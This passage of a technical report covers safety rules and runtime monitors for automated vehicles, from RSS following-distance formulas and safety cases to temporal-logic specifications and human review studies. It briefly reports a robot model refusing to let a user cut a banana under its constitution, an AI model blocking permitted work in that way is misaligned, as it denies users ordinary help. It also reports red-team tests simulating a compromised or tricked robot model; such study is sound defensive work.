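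Researchers have found it easiest to formalise laws about quantities a car can measure, such as distance. According to the survey in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), the first detailed analysis of motorway rules under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic gave no concrete formal version of most behavioural rules, including those for overtaking and right of way. The Convention doesn't cover the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends, so a developer relying on the Convention alone would have no rule for it.

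### A following distance from physics

Physics can replace "large enough" with a distance in metres. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes how RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind".

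For two cars in one lane, the worst case runs as follows. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to respond and may still be accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap at the start is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{front}}} \,\right]_+$$

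where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- $a_{\text{rear}}$ is the least it will brake afterwards;
- $a_{\text{front}}$ is the most the front car will brake;
- the bracket with a plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second, so it travels 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 44.1 metres and the safe gap to 40.6 metres.

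The formula comes with a proof that the rear car never hits the front car from behind. While the gap exceeds $d_{\min}$, the cars can't be touching. When the gap shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the rear car must respond as described and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that it can't hit the front car during this period, even if the front car brakes as hard as the assumption allows. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small. The proof also assumes that the front car never reverses and that its maximum braking is stronger than the rear car's guaranteed minimum. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed that no collisions occur in this one-lane case using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and derived monitors from the same model.

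The theorem is therefore exact, but the numbers that go into it are judgements. Here is how the safe gap changes when developers alter one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Safe gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Safe gap if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 62.6 m | 40.6 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m | 45.6 m |
| Response time is 0.5 s | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |
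| Rear car doesn't accelerate while responding | 45.0 m | 28.3 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 87.6 m | 65.6 m |

The row without acceleration matches the formula in *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's driving decisions before the car carries them out. SanDRA uses the formula to express the German distance rule. At a gap of 50 metres and with rear braking of 4 m/s², an RSS monitor would raise an alarm and a monitor with SanDRA's formula would not, although both use correct physics and the same braking figures.

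A wrong assumption can do far more harm than a needless alarm. Suppose the developers assume braking of 6 m/s² and the car keeps a gap of 40.6 metres, but the road surface allows only 4 m/s². In the formula's worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 13 m/s (48 km/h).

Developers can't assume the worst about everything. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the front car might stop instantly, the rear car must treat every moving vehicle as if it stood still, which makes normal traffic impossible. They describe a trade-off between soundness, meaning that the assumptions rarely fail in practice, and usefulness, meaning that the car can still drive among other people. They think regulators should set the assumed values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

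The formula also shows the flaw in the city car's two-second gap, which depends only on the car's own speed. At 15 m/s, the gap is 30 metres. On wet leaves, with a half-second response and no acceleration, that is exactly enough behind a vehicle that is also doing 15 m/s and brakes at 7.5 m/s², but the car needs 45 metres behind a stationary van. Physics shows that the gap must also depend on the other vehicle's speed, but the monitor still needs a figure for the road's grip.

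### How hard can the car ahead brake?

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. Shortly before the standard's final approval, IEEE (2022) published an overview that lists which properties of other road users a developer must make assumptions about in common driving scenarios. When the car follows another vehicle, the developer must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle brakes. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the list includes the pedestrian's speed, how fast they change direction, and their response time.

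The overview gives the limits as symbols without values, and the standard doesn't define what counts as passing or failing a scenario. Developers have to choose values that cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. IEEE (2024) later added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find such values, update them as a traffic scene develops, and validate them. According to IEEE, the standard was amended in 2025.

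Regulators had set very few of these numbers when the overview was written, and IEEE knew of only two. Germany allowed developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treated any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

Measurements don't settle which pedestrian speed a monitor should assume either. IEEE's review of 30 technical documents found average speeds of about 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for pedestrians at crosswalks, a maximum of 4.6 m/s in one study of jaywalkers, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running across an intersection, which is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinter. On a dry road the city car takes 2.5 seconds to stop from full speed. In that time a pedestrian covers less than 4 metres at 1.5 m/s, 11.5 metres at 4.6 m/s, and 31 metres at 12.4 m/s. A monitor designed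 for the highest speed would have to brake for people standing well back from the road. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't show which speed to use, since all of them have been measured.

The standard is more useful as a checklist. One of its scenarios is an intersection where a parked bus, a tree or a building hides other road users, so a developer working through the list would have to consider the cyclist from the side street, whom the city car's gap rule leaves out. But IEEE doesn't present its scenarios as exhaustive, and a developer can consider every one and still choose a bad number for it.

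### Challenges to the safety case

Littlewood and Rushby recommended taking monitoring rules from the safety case, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy provide a procedure for doing so. Developers go through the finished case element by element and ask what could foreseeably happen in operation that would defeat each one. They write each answer as a challenge, a statement that would defeat the claim if true, and name the evidence that would show it to be true. For each piece of evidence, they then decide what to monitor, which criterion to apply, and what value or event should trigger a response.

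Their example is the object detector whose safety case appeared in reduced form above. Some of the results are:

| Challenge | What to monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse in operation than its requirement demands | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the test results by 10% |
| Operating conditions differ from those predicted | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images fall outside the range of the test data |
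| The vehicle has changed since deployment | Physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Changes that may affect the software's performance | Notice of a modification |
| The detection software has changed | Software version | Any change to the detector | An unapproved version is running |
| The camera is out of calibration | Calibration records | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |

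In the example, the detector did comfortably better in tests than its safety requirement demanded, so a rate 10% worse than in the tests (the figure in the first row) would still meet the requirement. But it would suggest that something in the safety case no longer holds, while there is still time to investigate.

Counting across the fleet matters because chance strongly affects a single car's count over a short distance. Suppose tests found two misses per 1,000 miles, so the trigger is 2.2. If misses occur independently at the same rate on the road, about a third of 1,000-mile stretches will contain three or more by chance, and a single car would keep setting off the trigger even though its miss rate had not changed. Over a million miles, the fleet would expect 2,000 misses, and chance would almost never push the count above 2,200. Counting the misses is a separate problem, because the car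 has no ground truth to check against.

The challenge about the vehicle calls for a different kind of monitor, and the proposed one is a reporting process. If a workshop fits a new camera or processor, the test car may no longer represent the modified car, so somebody must notify the organisation responsible for the safety case of every modification. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy deliberately count such procedures as runtime monitors. Reporting can catch a change that the car's own software might never detect, since a replacement camera still delivers pictures. It works only if fleet owners, independent service centres, manufacturers and private owners all report their modifications, possibly across national borders.

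A trigger starts an assessment and doesn't by itself prove the car unsafe. Engineers may find that another sensor compensates for the detector's misses, or that they set the trigger badly, and they then record this rebuttal in the safety case. If they find no rebuttal, they may lower the speed limit, exclude certain conditions or ground the fleet. (Safety performance indicators, which tie a measurement and its threshold to one claim, follow a similar logic.)

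This approach usefully leads developers to monitor things they would not derive from physics or law, such as an overdue calibration. But they add monitors only for challenges they foresee, so the rules may still omit the crossing cyclist. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend periodic reviews to add monitors later, which helps only after the first day. They illustrate the method on a simplified example and leave its evaluation by independent engineers to future work, so their results don't yet show what share of real problems it would anticipate.

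Bloomfield and colleagues ask assessors to look more broadly for reasons to doubt the argument itself, such as an untreated hazard, personal bias or limited test coverage. They also suggest building a counter-case to refute the claim. An assessor trying to show that the city car is dangerous is more likely to think of the cyclist. But a general doubt such as "we may have missed a hazard" doesn't specify anything to measure, so it can lower confidence in the safety case without producing a rule.

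### Rules learned from recorded driving

Instead of choosing a threshold, engineers can fit it to data. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, leave a number open, and search recorded drives for the value that fits best. For the city car, the open number could be the time gap $\tau$:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}\,\bigl(d(t) - \tau\, v(t) \ge 0\bigr)$$

where $d(t)$ is the measured gap and $v(t)$ the car's speed. If all the recorded drives were safe, a natural choice is the strictest rule that none of them breaks. For a single drive, this is the smallest ratio of gap to speed:

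$$\hat\tau = \min_t \frac{d(t)}{v(t)}$$

The five readings from the first section give ratios of 2.53, 2.33, 2.07, 1.92 and 2.56 seconds, so the learned rule requires at least 1.92 seconds. This drive broke the original two-second rule, but once an engineer labels it safe, it becomes evidence for a weaker one.

With more drives, the engineer takes the smallest ratio across all of them. If the next drive resembles the $n$ recorded ones, its chance of breaking the learned rule is at most $1/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ drives is equally likely to contain the smallest ratio. After 999 drives, that chance is at most one in a thousand. This guarantee limits how often alarms will occur on similar roads, which developers need to know, but it doesn't limit how dangerous the accepted driving can be. If the recorded drivers habitually follow at 0.8 seconds and happen not to crash, the monitor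 will accept 0.8 seconds.

With recordings of crashes and near misses, engineers can search for the threshold, or even the whole formula, that best separates dangerous drives from safe ones. But dangerous drives are rare. If the few near misses on record all happened at dusk, a rule about light levels might separate the two groups perfectly and have nothing to do with the cause. An engineer can at least read a formula and notice that it refers to light, which is much harder with a neural network's weights. Data can also supply realistic values for the assumptions in RSS, such as how hard drivers usually brake, but data alone can't give a reason to think that common behaviour is safe.

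### Rules written by language models

Language models can help with the slow work of formalising text. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a tool that uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, a relative of signal temporal logic. A monitor can then use the output as a rule. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) sets out a broader research agenda in which language models help to write both the specifications and the monitors for autonomous systems. Such tools can't remove the ambiguity of a word like "generally", so the translation will fix one meaning, perhaps without anyone noticing.

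More test results exist for rules that remain in plain English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a language model to write "constitutions" for robots, which are lists of rules that engineers place in the prompt of the model that judges the robot's actions. The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator edits the photograph. The model then writes instructions that a robot might receive in the new scene, some of them harmful, along with rules that would prevent the harm. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Another step merges thousands of rules into a shorter list.

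The model can also amend its rules by generating a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewriting the rule to cover that situation, and repeating the process. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being. This would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions by how often the model's verdicts on instructions matched human judgements. They ran each test twice, once normally and once after telling the model to reverse its sense of good and bad while still obeying the constitution. The second run simulates a compromised model. Some of the results, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro, were:

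| Constitution | Normal | Compromised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

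The headline result of 84.3% is an average of the two runs. In normal operation, the best constitution in this table beat having no constitution by only about four percentage points, and the unamended list of 32 rules did worse than having none. The model without a constitution was at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it had to answer a vaguer question about whether an instruction was undesirable. Written rules helped far more when the model was compromised. Amending the rules raised the average for the 32 generated rules by 12 points but lowered it for Asimov's laws by 7, so amendment doesn't reliably help.

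Stronger evidence comes from a test on scenarios derived from hospital injury reports. Six rules generated from the edited photographs raised Gemini's agreement with human judgements from 89.7% to 94.7%, which nearly halved its errors. GPT-4 Turbo improved from 90.6% to 93.2% with the same six rules. The rules therefore helped with a different kind of danger and with another company's model. Both models are several generations old, so the comparison between constitutions is more informative than the absolute scores.

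A third test assumed that an attacker had already tricked a self-driving robot's main model into issuing a dangerous command, such as one to hit a pedestrian. A separate model with a constitution of 24 amended rules caught all seven commands, but so did a model with no constitution that was prompted to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. With only seven cases, one mistake would have changed the score by 14 percentage points.

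Constitutions cover dangers that nobody has a formula for, such as leaving a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. But their rules are much less exact than a safe gap in metres, and a language model has to interpret them every time. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because its constitution required it to protect fragile items. The best-scoring constitution is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, which makes it hard for people to review. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees. Google's later robot model, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), combines this kind of reasoning with conventional low-level safety systems, such as collision avoidance.

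For formal rules, Zheng and colleagues recommend using language models as assistants whose output others must check. They say engineers should confirm that a generated specification has correct syntax and consistent types, that some behaviour can satisfy it, that it traces back to a requirement, and that it agrees with how the system behaves. These checks would catch many mistakes, but a bad threshold can pass all of them. For example, a model might translate the German distance rule as "the gap is always at least the distance the car covers in one second". The formula is well formed, a car can satisfy it, it comes from a real law, and it agrees with plenty of recorded driving. But at 15 m/s, it allows the city car to come within 15 metres of a stationary van before the alarm, when the car needs 22.5 metres to stop on a dry road. Human reviewers may not notice that the number is wrong.

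## Can reviewers tell a right rule from a wrong one before deployment?

Researchers often recommend formal rules on the grounds that people can read them, unlike the weights of a neural network. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made this claim for temporal logic, found that none had tested it on people, and then ran their own test.

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

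In the experiment, 62 adults judged rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red robots, which never moved. Participants saw a starting position and an STL rule, and decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. The rules were shown as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

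On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but approving every rule would have scored about 50%, because half of the rules in the pool were valid.

Participants did well on valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right when a rule allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, instead of considering all the plans that the rule allowed. In a safety review, accepting a bad rule is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, which only takes some extra time, because the bad rule is then used on the road.

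Participants were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers, and the 13 who knew formal methods were highly confident in both. A manager therefore couldn't use reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals to check again. Greater familiarity with formal methods was associated with somewhat higher scores. Participants preferred the English text, but neither the format nor the rule's length or nesting made a significant difference to their accuracy.

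*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples would help. Its 55 participants chose only between "valid" and "invalid". One group simply judged the rules. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rule before calling it valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked each route against the rule and rejected any that broke it.

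The group that drew nothing scored 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback scored 66%, and the group that drew routes with feedback scored 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall accuracy of 65% (standard deviation 15 points) isn't clearly an improvement on the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rule they were meant to illustrate.

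Examples can also mislead. A rule is bad if any route that obeys it loses, so drawing three winning routes doesn't show that the rule is good. A better approach is to search for a losing route, as one participant did: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, might do better than experts in logic, but they leave that test to future work.

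### The missing "always"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that describes a sequence of states instead of measured quantities over time. They started the study after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and nobody noticed, though the audience included experts. They surveyed several classes of university students and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL.

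Participants made many more errors writing rules than reading them. In the two later student groups, 23% and 24% of translations from LTL into English were wrong, compared with 47% of translations from English into LTL in both groups. The researchers got 15% wrong when translating into English and 28% wrong when translating into LTL.

The most common writing error was to leave out an "always". For the city car, the rule would then be only

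$$d(t) - s(t) \ge 0$$

without the $\mathbf{G}$ in front. A monitor would check this at the first reading and never again. In the five readings from the first section, the first margin is +8 metres, so the drive would pass, although the gap becomes too small three seconds later. The formula still looks right, because an English speaker who says "the gap is at least the safe gap" usually means "always".

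Many students also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "the car stands still until the crossing is clear" is true only if the crossing becomes clear at some point, but they thought the rule would also hold if it never did. A developer with the same belief would write a monitor that reports a violation when a car keeps waiting for a pedestrian who never leaves.

### From the grid to an engineering team

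These percentages don't transfer directly to a company that builds cars. Most participants in the game experiments weren't trained in formal methods, and all worked alone, in a single session, on a task that was new to them. An engineering team knows its vehicle, can discuss a rule for weeks and has software to help. Siu and colleagues decline to predict real-world performance from their scores. They also cite earlier research on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

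How people work with a rule matters too. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used a structured interface to ask questions about an agent's behaviour, and mostly wrote and understood the underlying temporal-logic queries correctly. But asking when an agent changes lanes is easier than deciding whether a rule excludes every possible accident.

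Other differences make the engineers' task harder. The game had an exact definition of winning, and its rules were shorter than those a real mobile robot needs. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) gives an example from aerospace, a flight control system in a NASA aircraft simulation. Two of the system's requirements contradicted each other if a failed data link still reported a fault in another component. An automatic check found the contradiction, which had been missed by both the engineers who drafted the requirements and those who turned them into logic.

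Professionals would probably score well above 45%, but they may still tend to accept bad rules. Siu and colleagues found signs of this tendency when they reanalysed Greenman's data, which came from people who had all studied LTL.

### Translating the rule back into English

Language models can now catch many translation errors. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) had seven models turn 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes into STL. After each attempt, the system translated the formula back into English so a user could accept it or explain what was wrong. In one example, a user wanted a blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The first formula used "eventually" instead of "always", so the English version read that the blind would be closed "at some point". The user objected, and the model corrected the formula.

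The two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, got about 89% of the formulas right on the first attempt and 99.2% after feedback. Most of this gain depended on the content of the corrections. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% with specific corrections but only 89.9% when it was told only that the formula was wrong and to try again.

In the main benchmark, language models also played the user, so Ye and Yin asked experts to audit 634 formulas that the system had accepted. The experts confirmed 629. On 400 test cases, judgments based on a formula's English translation agreed with experts 99.5% of the time, compared with at most 94.4% for judgments that compared the formula directly with the requirement. With human users, the four strongest models produced a formula that the user accepted in 92.5% to 100% of sessions, although acceptance doesn't prove that a formula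 is correct.

English text had not helped Siu's game players, probably because they had to predict everything that a rule would allow, while Ye and Yin's users had to recognise what they had meant. The city car's developers would accept an accurate English version of the two-second rule because it matches what they intended, even though two seconds is too short on wet leaves.

Some newer tools show people examples instead of sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has a language model translate a requirement and then computes sequences of events on which different interpretations of it disagree. A developer who forgot the "always" could look at the city car's five readings and decide whether that drive should pass. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), users label examples as acceptable or not and answer questions in plain language, and the software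 works out the rule without ever showing them a formula. It identified every target rule in its benchmark with few questions. These methods suit people's abilities better than asking them to approve a formula, but they too recover only the rule that the user has in mind.

### Rules that nothing can break

Some mistakes are visible in the logic alone, so a computer can find them without knowing anything about roads. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example. The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A user with a background in formal logic wrote

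$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\bigl(v > 100 \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(v > 100)\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ stands for "eventually" (from "finally") and the arrow for "if … then". No drive can break this rule:

- If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, and logic counts the whole statement as true.
- If the speed stays above 100 for all 30 seconds, the statement is true at the start, because the next 20 seconds are all above 100.

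A parked car would pass. The user needed "and" instead of "if … then".

Dokhanchi and colleagues ran three automatic checks on 87 rules that people had written with a graphical tool. Five rules were always true or could never be true, nine contained a redundant condition, and five had a part that made no difference to the result. The last two faults often mean that the rule's writer misunderstood something. The remaining 68 rules passed, but this shows only that they are free of these faults. Most of the checks they report in detail took seconds or minutes, though one took 11 hours.

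A car can also satisfy a sensible rule in a test only because the situation the rule covers never arose. Suppose a rule requires the car to brake within one second if a pedestrian steps into the lane. On a test drive without pedestrians, the car satisfies this rule even if its brakes don't work. Dokhanchi and colleagues provide an algorithm that flags such drives, so developers can see how many of their successful tests exercised the rule.

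Sets of rules also need to be checked for consistency and realisability. Rules are consistent if at least one possible course of events satisfies them all. They are realisable, which is a stricter condition, if a system can satisfy them whatever its surroundings do. The city car's gap rule is consistent, because an empty road satisfies it, but it isn't realisable, because another driver can cut in 10 metres ahead and break it before the car can react. The developers could repair the rule by requiring a response, such as braking whenever the gap is too small, or by adding an assumption about how closely other drivers cut in.

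*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applied this check to requirements derived from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people get dressed. The check found conflicts among the requirements and showed that they didn't specify enough about the robot's initial state. Some checks ran out of time. The tool can't yet handle probabilities and drops them, so it couldn't properly check a requirement like the 95% detection rate for stop signs. For STL, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) still described efficiently checking whole sets of requirements for consistency as an important open problem.

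### A crash that breaks no rule

Developers can find a rule that is logical but inadequate by searching a simulator for a run that obeys the rule and still ends in harm. This automates what the participant with the "suicidal" robot did. The search needs separate definitions of the rule and the harm.

Here is a small illustrative example. The city car is driving at 15 m/s, 38 metres behind a van. Another car follows 10 metres behind the city car at the same speed. The van brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², and the city car begins to brake half a second later. The driver behind takes one more second to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s². The simulator tries different braking strengths for the city car:

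| | Gentle braking (5 m/s²) | Hard braking (7.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin above the safe gap to the van | 7.4 m | 7.4 m |
| Distance the city car covers while braking | 22.5 m | 15 m |
| Distance the car behind covers from the same moment | 30 m | 30 m |
| Gap the car behind needs | 7.5 m | 15 m |
| Gap it has | 10 m | 10 m |
| Result | Stops 2.5 m short | Hits the city car at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |

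The city car obeys the gap rule throughout both runs, but in the second it causes a collision that gentler braking would have avoided. The rule does not cover traffic behind the car. Developers could add a second rule that limits braking to 5 m/s² unless the gap ahead requires more.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers runs that only just satisfy a rule, since these are likely to include the awkward cases. That would work for a threshold slightly too low, but it would not single out this collision, because both runs satisfy the rule by the same margin. The margin measures only what is in the rule, so the software must search for harm directly.

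Harm is hard to define. In slides on testing automated vehicles, the Toyota Research Institute of North America points out that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement, and asks "unless what?". In the example, the driver behind was following too closely, so a developer might dismiss the crash as that driver's fault. If the definition of harm excludes every crash that someone else could have prevented, the search will never report this one, but if it includes every crash, the search will return many that no car could avoid. The search also can't find this crash unless the simulator includes a car behind, and a developer who forgot about following traffic when writing the rule may forget it again when building the simulation.

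### Replaying good drives

Developers can test a rule on recorded traffic, without having to imagine the test situations themselves. They run the monitor on recordings of ordinary, accident-free driving and examine each alarm. If the alarms come from plainly safe situations, the rule is too strict or its terms are badly defined. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* describes such a test for German motorway rules, in which the recordings helped refine the definitions step by step. Human drivers broke the formal rules to varying degrees. The paper leaves it to later work to determine which alarms were false and which violations the rules missed.

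An alarm on a drive that went well doesn't by itself show that the rule is wrong. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how drivers in Waymo's public motion dataset kept to safe distances and speed limits, and found that people usually deviate from such rules to some extent. It concludes that automated vehicles need to know about this behaviour to drive more flexibly. A safety reviewer could equally conclude that many drivers follow too closely and have been lucky. Loosening a rule until the alarms stop could therefore make it accept unsafe driving, as could fitting its threshold to recorded driving.

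Replay is much worse at revealing a missing rule. Recordings of safe drives don't help, because a perfect monitor and one that was switched off would both raise no alarms. Replay would reveal the case of the cyclist from the side street only if the recordings included a collision or near miss with a cyclist and someone had labelled it as dangerous. Replay also can't show what would have happened after an alarm, because the other drivers in a recording, such as the one behind the city car, don't react to the car's braking.

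### Reviewing the safety case

Reviewers of a safety case, like the participants in the game, can be tempted to look for support for a claim and stop once they find it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) discusses this confirmation bias, which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has long criticised. If the top claim is that the system is safe, developers may collect evidence for it and overlook evidence against it. The bias grows stronger when they write the argument after the design is fixed, because serious objections are then expensive to act on and the safety case can become a formality.

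The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 although it had a safety case. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. He also concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. The accident therefore supports both sides of the debate, since it shows that a safety case can give false reassurance and that a proper one might have revealed the danger.

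There is little good evidence beyond individual accidents. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. The main study of how effective safety cases are relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners reported on their own work. Accounts of successful large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms, such as the claim that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

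Habli and colleagues also explain why better evidence for safety cases is hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will develop the same system twice, with and without a safety case, to compare the results. Most other safety activities lack such evidence too. Habli and colleagues therefore suggest comparing safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed standards that prescribe what developers must do. Until someone makes that comparison, regulators who require safety cases, as the new United Nations rules for autonomous vehicles do, are relying more on plausible arguments and experience than on measured benefits.

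Hawkins proposes that developers look for challenges to a safety argument while they write it. They write one level of claims and look for challenges to it before adding the next. Some challenges contradict a claim directly, such as a report of a failure that should be impossible according to the safety case. Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as an objection to the method used to find hazards. Developers record each serious challenge and how they dealt with it. Independent reviewers later look for challenges that the developers missed.

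Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The first version of the argument covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The developers then ask whether the list is incomplete, and find from experience with earlier pumps that patients can have allergic reactions to the materials. They add this as a fourth hazard, with its own claim to support, and set up a process for users to report others. By looking for challenges, they find a hazard that they could not have found by checking the logic of the existing claims.

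But the pump is an invented example, and its author knew what the developers would find. Hawkins says that validating the method still requires more complex cases and independent developers. The method also relies on developers to look for flaws in their own work, which the experiments with STL suggest people don't do readily. Showing them a concrete failure, from a simulator or accident records, may help more than telling them to be critical.

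Reviewers can't settle some challenges before deployment, because the evidence will exist only once the system is in use. Hawkins leaves these to runtime monitoring, which helps only if a monitor can recognise the failure when it happens.

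## What can a monitor detect when nobody supplies the right answer?

When the city car's network misses a pedestrian, its output looks normal. The list of detected objects is one entry short, and nothing marks the gap. In testing, people label the pedestrians in every picture, so engineers can count the misses. The car has no labels on the road, so its monitor has to measure something else that tends to accompany errors. There are four main substitutes. Each rests on a starting claim that can fail in both directions, as these examples for the city car show:

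| What the monitor measures | Starting claim | Missed alarm | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar inputs are the dangerous ones | The network misses an ordinary pedestrian in good light | The network correctly detects a van in an unusual colour |
| The network's own uncertainty | Confidence is low when the network is wrong | It overlooks a pedestrian but scores every car in the picture highly | It gives a low score to a distant cyclist who is really there |
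| Disagreement between sensors or over time | Correct measurements agree with each other | Camera and radar both miss a person behind a parked van | A child steps out from behind the van and "appears" between two frames |
| A second model's prediction of errors | Future errors resemble the recorded ones | A software update introduces a new kind of error | Haze resembles the recorded failures, but the network copes |

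### Unfamiliar pictures

Networks usually do worse on inputs unlike their training data, so many researchers have built monitors that look for such inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. It is hard to say how different an input must be to count as out-of-distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a classifier's test pictures in three steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step the classifier still got four in five pictures right, so a monitor that rejected every brightened picture would mostly be rejecting correct answers.

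Guérin and colleagues also worked out how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would help. They built 27 test collections that mixed familiar pictures with novel, distorted or maliciously altered ones. Because they knew which were which, they could simulate a monitor that never confused the two groups. In the easiest case, the unfamiliar pictures showed objects the classifier had never learned to name, so its answer was bound to be wrong. Even then, the perfect monitor usually missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar pictures. The monitor did worse on distorted and altered pictures, many of which it rejected even though the classifier had got them right.

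Dario and colleagues measured the same problem on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test pictures. One monitor checked each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied it is) and number of edges, and rejected pictures whose values were extreme compared with the training data. It rejected 19% of the pictures and caught 20% of the errors, about as many as it would have caught by rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

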